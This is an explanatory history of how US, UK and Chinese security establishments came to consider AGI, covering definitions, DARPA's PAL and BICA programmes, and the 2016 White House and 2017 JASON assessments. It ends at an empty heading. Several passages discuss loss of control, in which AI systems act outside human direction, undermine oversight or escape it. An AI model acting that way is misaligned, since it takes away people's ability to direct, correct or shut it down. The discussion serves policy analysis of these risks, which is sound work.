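# How national security establishments in the US, UK and China came to take AGI seriously

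## What AGI means here and how to read what security bodies say in public

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Armed forces have long bought narrow AI, such as software that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, but AGI would be a single system able to do most of the thinking work that people do. Defence and intelligence bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and China have taken up the idea at different times and for different reasons. In the United States, the Pentagon was funding research into human-like machine reasoning in the early 2000s, government advisers set AGI aside in 2016 and 2017, and Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to set up a committee to plan for it.

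Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from published laws, strategies, reports and speeches. They need some care to read, partly because officials use terms loosely and partly because a speech is very different evidence from a statute.

### The terms

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that AGI and molecular manufacturing went far beyond the Pentagon's picture of future war and could set off an arms race between rough equals. Gubrud's definition, one of many quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), covers systems that equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The term did not catch on then. *How Far Are We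 From AGI* (2024) recounts that it came back in 2001, when the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a book title and a colleague, Shane Legg, suggested adding "general" to "artificial intelligence".

Later definitions set different standards. In one well-known six-level scheme, "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard and splits general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though developers have since released much stronger models. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, and because the definition requires breadth, its strength in mathematics does not make up for that gap.

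Some researchers think trying to define AGI is misconceived. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not meaningfully general, and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. The second complaint applies with some force to governments, which seldom attach a test to the word. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that Congress left AGI undefined in the December 2025 defence law, although an earlier version of the bill had defined it as AI that might equal or surpass human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". The discarded wording is vague but good enough for reading official papers, because it is based on breadth and human-level ability, regardless of how the machine works.

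*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) uses "narrow AI" for systems that engineers design for specific tasks. General-purpose AI falls between narrow AI and AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, uses the term for systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. That bar is low enough that the Report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecules, as general-purpose, though nobody would call it a general mind. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

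Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in most fields. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the industry usually understands the word this way too. AGI need not be superintelligent, and *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) warns against reading AGI as an all-knowing, all-powerful machine. Military writers sometimes conflate the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats them as synonyms and defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities. The distinction matters for policy because a machine that can do an analyst's job raises questions about staffing, espionage and who gets it first, while one that outthinks every analyst raises the question of whether its owners can still direct it.

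The second worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Experts disagree on how severe the situation must be before the term applies. The *Safety Report* reserves it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that ignored its operators' instructions for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would not meet the *Safety Report*'s. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition in AI research and in other safety-critical industries, and found none clear enough to act on.

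Experts also disagree about likelihood. Some of those cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. According to the Report, the worst cases would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Defence ministries directly affect the opportunity, since they decide which networks and weapons an AI system can reach and what it may do there without approval.

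### The bodies

A national security establishment consists of a state's defence ministry, armed forces and intelligence agencies, together with the official advisers and commissions that serve them. Seven names recur in the three countries:

- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays universities and companies to do high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also gone by "Department of War" since September 2025.)
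- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and publishes their annual threat assessment, a judgement of the dangers facing the country.
- The UK Ministry of Defence runs the British armed forces and publishes long-range forecasts of the world they may have to fight in.
- GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency and also defends the country's networks.
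- MI5 is Britain's domestic security service, which deals with terrorism, spying and sabotage.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military, and it answers to the Communist Party.
- The Politburo is the group of about two dozen senior officials who lead that party.

### What each kind of document shows

The most useful question to ask of a public text is who has to do something because of it.

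Laws and executive orders rank first on that test. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. President Trump signed one on AI, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, and the government's gazette, the Federal Register, published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for legislators, lists the order's tasks with a lead agency and a due date for each. The Committee on National Security Systems, for example, had 30 days to make the cybersecurity of national security systems a priority. Orders are easier to undo than statutes, which take another vote of Congress to remove. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

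An agency strategy states what the agency's leaders intend, which may differ from what legislators told them to do. The December 2025 defence law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems against a framework covering testing, security and ethical principles. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy based on the premise that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus suspects that the framework will be less focused on safety in practice than it looks on paper. That seems right, so the ranking shouldn't be applied too mechanically. The strategy is probably a better guide than the law to what officers will do in the short term, even though the law is better evidence of what the American state has bound itself to do.

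Advisory bodies and commissions can only recommend, and a government can shelve their reports without explanation. These reports are often the best-argued documents in the record, because members have room to reason at length and do not have to carry out what they propose. Threat assessments do not commit a government to act either, since intelligence analysts judge how serious a danger is and leave the response to others.

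Speeches may signal very little. In December 2026 Trump said that "we have to be a little bit careful" with AI, but the remark did not give any official a task or a deadline. A speech deserves more weight when it announces a decision, or when its language later appears in an order or a budget.

Papers from military colleges can be mistaken for official policy because their covers look official. Stewart (2015) wrote *Strong Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for the Joint Military Operations Department of the US Naval War College. The paper is evidence that the subject had reached at least one classroom by 2015, but not of Navy policy. The Marine Corps article that merges AGI with superintelligence is not evidence of official policy either.

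This ranking fits the US and UK better than China. The Communist Party directs the Chinese state, so a published summary of a Politburo meeting can carry more weight with ministries than a regulation does, even though the ranking would place it with speeches.

### What secrecy hides

Classification hides much of what an outsider would most like to see, including spending on particular programmes, the performance of the state's own systems, and what spies have learned about laboratories abroad. Public texts sometimes reveal that secret material exists. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that the June 2026 order provides for secret benchmarking of AI and for government access to new models ahead of everyone else. Governments also hold classified threat intelligence that even AI companies cannot see, so officials may be acting for reasons that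 are never published.

A ministry's silence about AGI is weak evidence that it has ignored the subject, because it may have a programme that it prefers not to advertise. An explicit mention is stronger evidence of interest, but officials also have motives for what they say in public. Agencies have reason to emphasise a rival's progress when they want money, and to call their own work routine when they want to avoid scrutiny.

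Public documents are much better evidence of framing, meaning the kind of problem that officials take AGI to be. Officials write these documents for people who have to act on them: legislators who vote on budgets, allies, contractors, and a large staff, many of whom will never see the classified version. The framing therefore affects what these people do, whether or not the officials privately believe it. For example, subordinates ask for chips and data centres if a minister describes AGI as a race, but for tests and a way to switch it off if the minister describes it as an accident waiting to happen.

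The public framing in any single document could be cover for something else. That is harder to believe when different authors keep up the same framing for years, and when appointments and unclassified spending, which outsiders can check, shift to match it.

### A scale for priority

Officials can mention AGI to dismiss it or to fund it, so counting mentions is a poor measure of how seriously they take it. The scale below has five steps, and its example sentences are invented.

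| Step | Place of AGI in the document | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | "The Army will put image-recognition software on its reconnaissance drones." |
| 1 | Named and set aside | "Artificial general intelligence is a topic for academic debate and has no bearing on current defence needs." |
| 2 | To be watched or researched | "Analysts should follow foreign progress toward AGI and report any sign of a breakthrough." |
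| 3 | Given an owner, a deadline or money | "The Deputy Secretary shall deliver a plan for AGI by 1 March." |
| 4 | The reason for binding measures | "Because AGI could escape human control, no company may train a model above this size without a licence." |

The gap between steps 0 and 1 is larger than it looks, because somebody who writes that AGI is irrelevant has at least considered it, and has usually given a reason that later events can test. Talk starts to have consequences at step 3, because a named official can be held responsible for being late or wrong in a way that "analysts" in general cannot. Congress's December 2025 provision is at step 3 because it orders the creation of a committee.

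Officials who see AGI as a prize can reach step 3 as easily as those who see it as a danger, and a ban and a crash programme to build AGI could both sit at step 4. A higher number therefore does not mean more fear. The kind of document also matters, because a commission can call for licences without binding anyone, while a single clause in a defence law can put a dozen senior people to work.

### The word and the idea

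A search for "AGI" in the archives would give a misleading history. It would miss DARPA-funded programmes that pursued general machine cognition without using the term. It would also count Chinese texts about ordinary chatbots as texts about AGI, because the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Giella reports that since September 2026 American agencies have been under orders to write "Super Intelligence" for everything that meets the legal definition of AI. Anyone who took that label at face value would conclude that the whole federal government had begun preparing for AI more intelligent than humans.

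A better test is whether the writers describe a machine that could do most of the cognitive work people do, whatever they call it. Stewart's "strong artificial intelligence" is an older term, like "human-level AI". Some writers use these terms to mean human parity and others to mean something far above it, so readers have to check each use. Comparisons with human ability are a good sign that a writer has AGI in mind, as are descriptions of one system moving between unrelated tasks. A long list of separate applications usually suggests the writer does not.

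The test does not settle every case. Some Chinese documents use the ambiguous phrase once, in a list, with no context to show which sense the drafters meant, and they may not have needed to choose. In such cases it is safer to read the phrase in its weaker sense, general-purpose AI, until a later text from the same body clearly uses the stronger sense.

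## DARPA's search for human-like machine reasoning, 2002 to 2018

The US military funded attempts at broad machine intelligence long before "AGI" was a common term. In 1983, as Fikes and Garvey recount in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to "create machine intelligence". Its three showcase projects were an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. DARPA stopped funding the vehicle in 1988, after trials in which it crossed open country at walking pace, and then mostly funded work on separate abilities such as planning and speech. In 2002 it returned to the idea of combining them in one system.

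### A cure for brittle software

Brachman and Lemnios, the two heads of DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office, set out the new plan in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (2002). They argued that cheap processors and memory had encouraged engineers to build systems so complex that people could hardly understand or maintain them, and that this complexity gave intruders more openings. They wanted computers that would look after themselves. Such a computer would learn from experience and advice, explain what it was doing and why, reflect on its mistakes, and respond to surprise as robustly as natural systems can. The last requirement extended the plan from software maintenance to general cognition, because nobody can list every surprise in advance and program a response to it.

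The research might progress from programs that helped to debug themselves to agents that could perceive the world and converse, and eventually to "truly intelligent" systems of many parts. The office chose to start with assistants. A commander's assistant, for example, would work with the same officer for years, learn to anticipate the officer's needs and take over the paperwork.

Brachman and Lemnios admitted that many of these goals were old, and gave three reasons for trying again. Hardware would soon match the computing power of animal brains and perhaps human ones, neuroscience had produced new models of how the brain works, and AI had succeeded in practical jobs such as controlling spacecraft. They conceded that no single reason was decisive, and even together the three look thin, because fast hardware does not supply the program to run on it. Four years later Richard Granger, a brain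 researcher on a DARPA project, said in the Neurology Reviews article *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* that engineers still could not match the perception of a mouse or a dog.

DARPA also funded a way to measure progress. Rolfe and Haugh (2004), in *Integrated Cognition*, proposed a list of the ingredients of cognition and used it to assess existing cognitive architectures, designs for how the parts of a mind fit together. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. Their later summary, *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures* (2018), presents the work as a way to assess machines with human-level intelligence, and notes that no research had yet produced a computer as intelligent as a five-year-old child.

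### The assistant

The largest programme from the 2002 vision was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). In July 2003, DARPA announced PAL's first contracts, which gave $22 million to SRI International, a research institute in California, and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon University (DARPA, 2003). Each contract covered the first phase of five years' work. SRI brought in 20 other institutions. DARPA promised systems that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain themselves and deal intelligently with situations they had never met.

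The planned tasks were modest. Carnegie Mellon's system would organise a manager's email, plan meetings, allocate office space and write quarterly reports. SRI called its system CALO, after a Latin word for a soldier's servant, and wanted it to handle routine office work and help when something unexpected happened. The military reason for the work was staffing. On its programme page, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, DARPA observed that command centres needed hundreds of people to support a few decision-makers. It hoped that software assistants would make those centres smaller, more mobile and harder to hit.

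DARPA tested for learning, the most general part of the plan. Each year the teams had to show how much their system improved after a week of learning, so a program whose engineers had written in all the answers beforehand would have shown no improvement. In early 2008 DARPA told Congress, in its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008), that it had an assistant that could learn its user's activities, interests and priorities, and use what it learned to prepare briefings, sort email and find relevant documents. DARPA had tried the technology on real data from US Strategic Command and was preparing it for the Army's command software. SRI turned some of the work into a start-up, Siri, which Apple bought.

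PAL's planners also thought about control, but mainly as a matter of convenience. One goal in DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) was "advisable" software, which soldiers could direct in ordinary language. Their advice could range from a broad policy to a specific order, and the system would translate it into a form it could execute. Both that document and DARPA's 2006 *Budget Item Justification Sheet* called for the translation to allow "verification of purpose and intent". Researchers who worry about loss of control want something similar. But DARPA's concern was that a machine might misunderstand its instructions, and neither document discusses a machine that understands them and does something else.

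### The brain project

DARPA's Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme had a goal much closer to AGI. Its call for proposals, reproduced in the blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), set the ultimate goal of computer models that could "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations". An appendix listed some 400 functions of the human brain, including creativity, frustration and learning about tastes. DARPA also described the distinction between narrow AI and AGI without using those terms. As quoted in Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?*, it said that engineers could write specialised software for almost any well-defined problem, but their systems lacked the "general, flexible learning abilities of human cognition".

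The design phase ran from October 2005 to about November 2006. DARPA paid teams of neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists to draw up plans for a mind, and they differed widely over where to begin. Randall O'Reilly's group at the University of Colorado planned to join its separate models of three brain regions into one agent. The University of Maryland team wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities, and kept the agent's surroundings simple to concentrate on making its parts work together. A team at George Mason University held that no machine would reach human-level cognition without a concept of itself. Its design, outlined in the university's *BICA Project*, gave the agent a set of basic beliefs about its Self.

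The people involved disagreed about the purpose of the effort. O'Reilly told Neurology Reviews that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", after which machines could do virtually anything humans do. David Gunning, the DARPA official in charge, told the same magazine that the goal was not to create general systems that think like humans. He expected systems that would be highly skilled in particular applications and able to carry knowledge over to similar situations, but with nothing like a person's breadth.

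Both had reasons to slant their accounts. A researcher hoping for a second contract has reason to make the project sound historic, and an official defending a budget has reason to make it sound achievable. The call for proposals is better evidence than either interview, since the teams had to write their bids to fit it. It mostly supports O'Reilly's account of the ultimate aim, though Gunning was probably right about what could be achieved in the next five years.

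DARPA scaled back its plans for testing even before the project ended. In February 2005 it planned to develop two sets of tests: a "cognitive decathlon" of specific skills, such as visual perception and memory, and a set of problems that would each require many abilities at once. In its plans of February 2006, DARPA kept only the decathlon. A machine could do well in the decathlon by using a separate program for each skill, so DARPA had dropped the tests that would have shown whether a machine had general intelligence.

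### Why DARPA stopped

DARPA never built the designs. Coughlin (2007) broke the news in a New Jersey newspaper on 15 March, in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*. The design phase had cost about $9.5 million, and the building phase would have taken five years and cost $50 million to $100 million. Gunning confirmed by email that "DARPA has decided to not pursue BICA phase 2", but the agency refused to let him be interviewed. DARPA was still inviting proposals on its website, which may explain why Route Fifty reported that August that the second phase was under way.

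There is only poor contemporary evidence for the claim, often repeated in later accounts, that DARPA found the project too ambitious. The only official reason came from a spokeswoman, who cited "changing priorities" and added that the agency reviewed its programmes every 18 months in light of resources and technical progress. Mark Gluck, a neuroscientist on the project, told Coughlin that it was hard to know at the outset whether it was too ambitious, and "All we know is it's dead." A day later the blog post *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007) mentioned excessive ambition as "speculation". By 2009 an online encyclopedia described it as "reportedly" the reason. Conscious Entities (2007), a blog on the philosophy of mind, listed difficulty as one possible reason, along with budget shifts and unease about giving weapons minds of their own, since a machine that can make sensible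 new decisions when plans fail can also go out of control. Nothing from DARPA suggests that this unease played any part.

Congress's cuts to the cognitive computing budget are a more promising explanation. DARPA justifies its budget request to Congress each February, and successive documents give different figures for the same fiscal year (which starts the previous October). The table shows the whole cognitive computing budget in millions of dollars, using figures from the three sheets already cited, DARPA's 2007 *Budget Item Justification Sheet*, and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010).

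| Date of document | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2007 | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 200.8 | 241.0 | 274.2 | 309.2 |
| February 2006 | 163.4 | 220.1 | 235.0 | 246.2 |
| February 2007 | 159.2 | 180.0 | 202.4 | 219.2 |
| February 2008 | – | 165.4 | 145.3 | 134.4 |
| February 2010 | – | – | 122.8 | 90.1 |

Congress cut $35 million from the main cognitive computing project in fiscal 2006 and $41.2 million from the wider budget in fiscal 2007. In 2005 DARPA had expected to spend $309 million in fiscal 2011, but it ended up requesting $90 million for that year. Some of the drop occurred because DARPA moved maturing parts of PAL and some security research into other accounts.

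Still, the cuts don't explain the cancellation well. The budget line that had included the brain-inspired research kept the $33.1 million DARPA had planned for fiscal 2007, while the line for the assistant lost $30 million. A spokeswoman told Coughlin that DARPA was trimming only $300,000 from its cognitive programmes for fiscal 2008. The agency could have funded at least a smaller building phase, but chose to spend the money on other things. It may have preferred projects that would help troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sooner. Some critics suspected DARPA of this in general, although a budget analyst Coughlin consulted had seen no convincing data for it. Brachman's departure in 2005 may have mattered too. O'Reilly also conceded that nobody had a good way to measure progress. One idea was to train the software on a video game and then grade it on a new one.

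### From three waves to AI Next

After 2007, DARPA continued to pursue better machine learning through smaller projects. It funded systems that learned to plan medical evacuations from a single expert demonstration, and others intended to learn from a graded curriculum, as a pupil does. A more ambitious programme, Physical Intelligence, aimed to demonstrate "the first intelligence engineered from first principles", a phrase quoted in the 2009 blog post.

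John Launchbury, then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave the agency's best-known account of where this work was heading in a 2017 talk that divided AI into three waves. (The JASON group of scientific advisers also heard from Launchbury before recommending that the Pentagon set AGI aside.) In the first wave, engineers wrote experts' knowledge into rules, as in tax software, which reasons well within its rules but doesn't learn. In the second, statistical learning, engineers train models on large amounts of data. These models recognise faces and speech well, but Launchbury thought they had little ability to reason. The third wave, "contextual adaptation", would consist of systems that build their own models of how things in the world work and use them to explain what they see. A second-wave system may need tens of thousands of examples to recognise handwritten digits, whereas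 a system with a model of how a hand forms each digit might need only one or two.

The third-wave idea was not as new as it sounded. DARPA's 2006 plans for learning research already aimed to combine statistical methods with background knowledge, so that a system could act sensibly the first time it met a new situation. The idea was also narrower than AGI. A third-wave system would understand its own subject and adapt within it, but knowing how hands draw digits would not help it plan a convoy. Second-wave methods have since gone much further than Launchbury's scheme allowed. Statistical learning produced GPT-5, which received full marks for mathematics.

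Two DARPA programmes in this period aimed to develop abilities that a general system would need. Lifelong Learning Machines, which began in 2017, sought systems that would keep learning in use without forgetting. Most AI systems stop learning once released, and tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Continual learning is only one component of general intelligence, but GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory suggests that it was a good one to work on.

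Machine Common Sense, which DARPA announced in October 2018, had a broader aim. One group of researchers would build models that learn as infants do and compare what the models learned with what children know by 18 months. Another would build a store of everyday knowledge, largely from the web, that could answer questions about ordinary situations. DARPA argued that a lack of common sense was perhaps the biggest barrier between the narrow AI of the day and the more general AI it hoped for. The programme's first manager was Gunning, who had denied in 2006 that BICA was about general systems.

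In September 2018 DARPA gathered its work on AI into a campaign called AI Next, worth more than $2 billion over several years. Its stated purpose was to bring about the third wave, in which machines would be partners to people instead of tools. But the total is a poor measure of interest in general intelligence, because it covered existing programmes as well as new ones, and included practical jobs such as speeding up security clearances.

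### How far this was AGI research

The case for calling this early AGI work rests on what DARPA asked for. It wanted machines that could cope with unforeseen situations, sponsored a way to measure human-level intelligence, and invited scientists to design a mind in its BICA program.

The spending suggests otherwise. The budget line for the assistant received about $170 million between fiscal 2005 and 2008, counting the latest figure DARPA gave for each year. The design phase of BICA received less than a tenth of that. The armed forces got software that helped staff officers with information and planning, and the public got a voice assistant on a phone. Ambitious aims are also easy to write, and DARPA's managers have to promise something revolutionary to win approval.

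BICA's design phase seems to deserve the name. It had a general aim, a manager, a timetable and money, which puts it at step 3 of the priority scale for about a year. The 2002 vision and Machine Common Sense belong at step 2. In both, general intelligence was a distant goal worth researching, but the money went to assistants in the first and to a single missing ability in the second. PAL and Lifelong Learning Machines had their own owners and budgets, but as work on AGI itself they also reach step 2 at most. AI Next is harder to place because it was mostly an umbrella for other programs, and step 2 is a generous rating.

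None of this shows that the wider defence establishment took general intelligence seriously. The initiative came from one research office, whose job was to back ideas that would probably fail, and Congress repeatedly cut its budget. DARPA presented human-like reasoning to legislators as an engineering project that would reduce staffing needs and make software more robust. In its budget documents, it described the armed forces' own computers as the problem and did not mention a foreign rival that might build a thinking machine first.

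## Why US government advisers set AGI aside in 2016 and 2017

By 2016 some well-known people were describing human-level AI as a danger. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and AI researchers signed an open letter that welcomed AI's benefits and warned of its pitfalls. Hawking also told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game long thought to require general human intelligence.

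Two groups of advisers considered what the US government should do about AGI, and both advised it to change very little for the time being. A White House council reported in October 2016, and a panel of scientists reported to the Pentagon in January 2017.

### The White House's case for waiting

The White House set out its view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Most of the subcommittee's members came from civilian agencies, but the Department of Defense, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also had seats, so the security agencies presumably had a chance to object.

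The council defined general AI as a notional system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away. It reasoned that narrow AI consisted of solutions to separate problems, each apparently needing its own methods, and that decades of attempts to broaden those solutions had made little progress. It therefore did not take a machine's success at one task as evidence that general AI was near.

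The council acknowledged that such forecasts are unreliable. It cited a review in which technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead rarely beat a coin flip, and a survey of AI researchers in which half thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. The covering letter still called broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. That forecast runs to 2036 and could still prove right, but the reasoning behind it is less convincing now that a single model can write software, translate, solve mathematical problems and interpret photographs.

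The council also wrote that long-term worry about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, which would build its capacity to handle worse ones later. It also recommended funding research into longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but not to make the possibility the main driver of policy.

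This was a good argument in 2016. No existing system would have been worth licensing as a possible superintelligence, and money for safety research would have been well spent whether or not the fears were justified. But the argument weakens as capable systems get closer, because some measures make sense only if the fears have some basis. A government that expects only better image recognition has little reason to test whether a company's model could escape human control. The council should have set a date when its advice would lapse, or at least given some way to tell when it no longer applied.

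The council did propose some monitoring. The AI subcommittee would report regularly to senior officials on progress toward milestones, the government would watch for the same milestones in other countries, and companies would keep officials informed of their own progress. The council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and so harder to monitor.

Researchers disagreed about which milestones would show that general AI was approaching. Some suggested a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did the full range of housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for one method that replaced several, or for progress in transfer learning, where a model applies what it learned on one task to another. The council imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese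 into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models have since done all of this, while household robots lag well behind. The council never said what the government should do differently once a milestone was reached.

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a companion document released the same day, was more ambitious about research. It came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates unclassified computing research. The plan also described general AI as decades away, but argued for long-term public funding because reaching it would need a sustained effort. It called for research on the safety of systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing and to check that they still behaved as their designers intended.

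President Obama put the priorities more bluntly in an interview with Wired that month. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* quotes his directive to the national security team as "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry instead about hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems. He was ranking the dangers, and the word "yet" left open that machines might become one. Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future* quotes him attributing his impression of how things stood to "my top science advisers".

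Some readers thought the White House was playing the subject down. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public. That is possible, but the report included a paragraph describing how superintelligent machines could drive humanity extinct, which officials trying to avoid alarm could have left out.

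### What the Pentagon asked its scientists

The Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) from JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The office was much more enthusiastic about AGI in its instructions, which are reproduced in an appendix, than JASON was in the report.

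The office complained that intelligent robots worked reasonably well in structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that mattered to the armed forces. DARPA had made a similar complaint about brittle software in 2002. The office wrote that to get versatile machines, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". David Han, the official who arranged the briefings, gave one called "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence" on the first day, and 7 of the 17 briefings had general or human-level intelligence in their titles.

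The instructions ended with four questions, one of them in two parts. The table paraphrases them and the replies.

| The Pentagon's question | The reply from JASON |
|---|---|
| Have there been the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire and organise knowledge in a general way? | Generally no. Progress was enormous but still specific to each domain. |
| Can researchers now create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain settings? | Deep learning worked in some open settings, notably for self-driving cars in cities, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. |
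| Does the neuroscience of social cognition explain enough to design machines that people will trust? | No. |
| Does it explain enough to design machines that represent their users' goals, plans and perspectives? | There was considerable potential, subject to doubts about reliability. |
| Can people trust AI agents, and verify that they will do what is wanted? | Verification and validation were "immature". |

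The last answer has held up best. JASON explained that a deep neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training, so nobody can work out how it will respond to every possible input. The panel described a network that correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like noise, people still saw a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The panel thought such errors might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons, and urged the Pentagon to help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline.

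The office had taken its question about trust from the 2015 open letter, which it attributed to "many leading AI researchers" and scientists from other fields. The panel's introduction named Hawking and Musk among the letter's "luminaries", then said the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It offered little support for this. It relied mainly on a Stanford University panel that had looked only as far as 2030 and found no "imminent threat to humankind", which did not rule out a later one.

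The word "uninformed" is also hard to reconcile with the people involved, although experts still disagree about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the research agenda that went with the letter, and NITRD quoted that agenda in its plan. Russell also briefed JASON on the prospects for general intelligence.

### Progress one domain at a time

The report's case against AGI, made over several chapters, is roughly that the recent gains in AI did little to bring AGI closer because they came from deep learning, which advanced one domain at a time. The report also argues that the armed forces' plans did not depend on AGI, so the Pentagon's portfolio of AGI research should be "modest".

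The claim about separate domains was fair in 2016. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple units, usually on large sets of labelled examples. One network learned to recognise faces and another to transcribe speech, and neither could do the other's task.

But JASON had also described work that gave reason to take AGI seriously. DeepMind had used a single algorithm to play 43 Atari video games, giving it only the screen pixels and the instruction to maximise the score, and it played about half of them better than people. The panel also explained how to train a language model. The network reads a sentence one word at a time and learns to predict the next word, and in doing so builds an internal representation of everything it has read so far. Engineers could then use that representation to translate the sentence or answer questions about it.

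Today's general models grew out of that exercise. Developers changed the network's design and trained it on a large share of the web's text, but kept the task of predicting what comes next. Text covers nearly every subject, so a model that learns to predict it well learns something about all of them. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives higher scores to models with broader abilities.

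The JASON panel did not foresee how far companies would scale up training, though it knew most of the relevant facts. It noted that bigger networks and bigger data sets gave better results, and that the available computing power set the limit. Engineers at the time chose networks that they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips. JASON calculated that doubling both the network and the data would require hardware four times as fast to stay within the two weeks. It expected most future gains to come from better-designed chips and more efficient networks. Companies pursued both, but they also bought chips by the tens of thousands and let training run for months.

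The panel's definitions made this mistake easier to make. It classed AGI as a small part of knowledge representation and reasoning, an older branch of AI, so it would not count advances in vision or language as advances in AGI. It also defined AGI both as the ability to perform any intellectual task a person can and as the ability to form and sustain one's own goals. The second definition allowed it to say that the Pentagon's autonomous ships and aircraft were "not even a small step" toward AGI, because they only followed complex rules.

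A model that carries out instructions in a thousand fields goes a long way toward the first standard, breadth, but may not meet the second, having goals of its own. The panel was wrong about breadth, but its view of machines with their own goals is still defensible, since people usually set the goals that today's AI agents pursue. Retellings of the study tended to lose this distinction. In January 2017, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in its report on the study that sentient machines were a long way off and "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". That was stronger than anything in the study, and it concerned sentience, which a machine does not need to do an analyst's job.

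### AlphaGo and the tip bag

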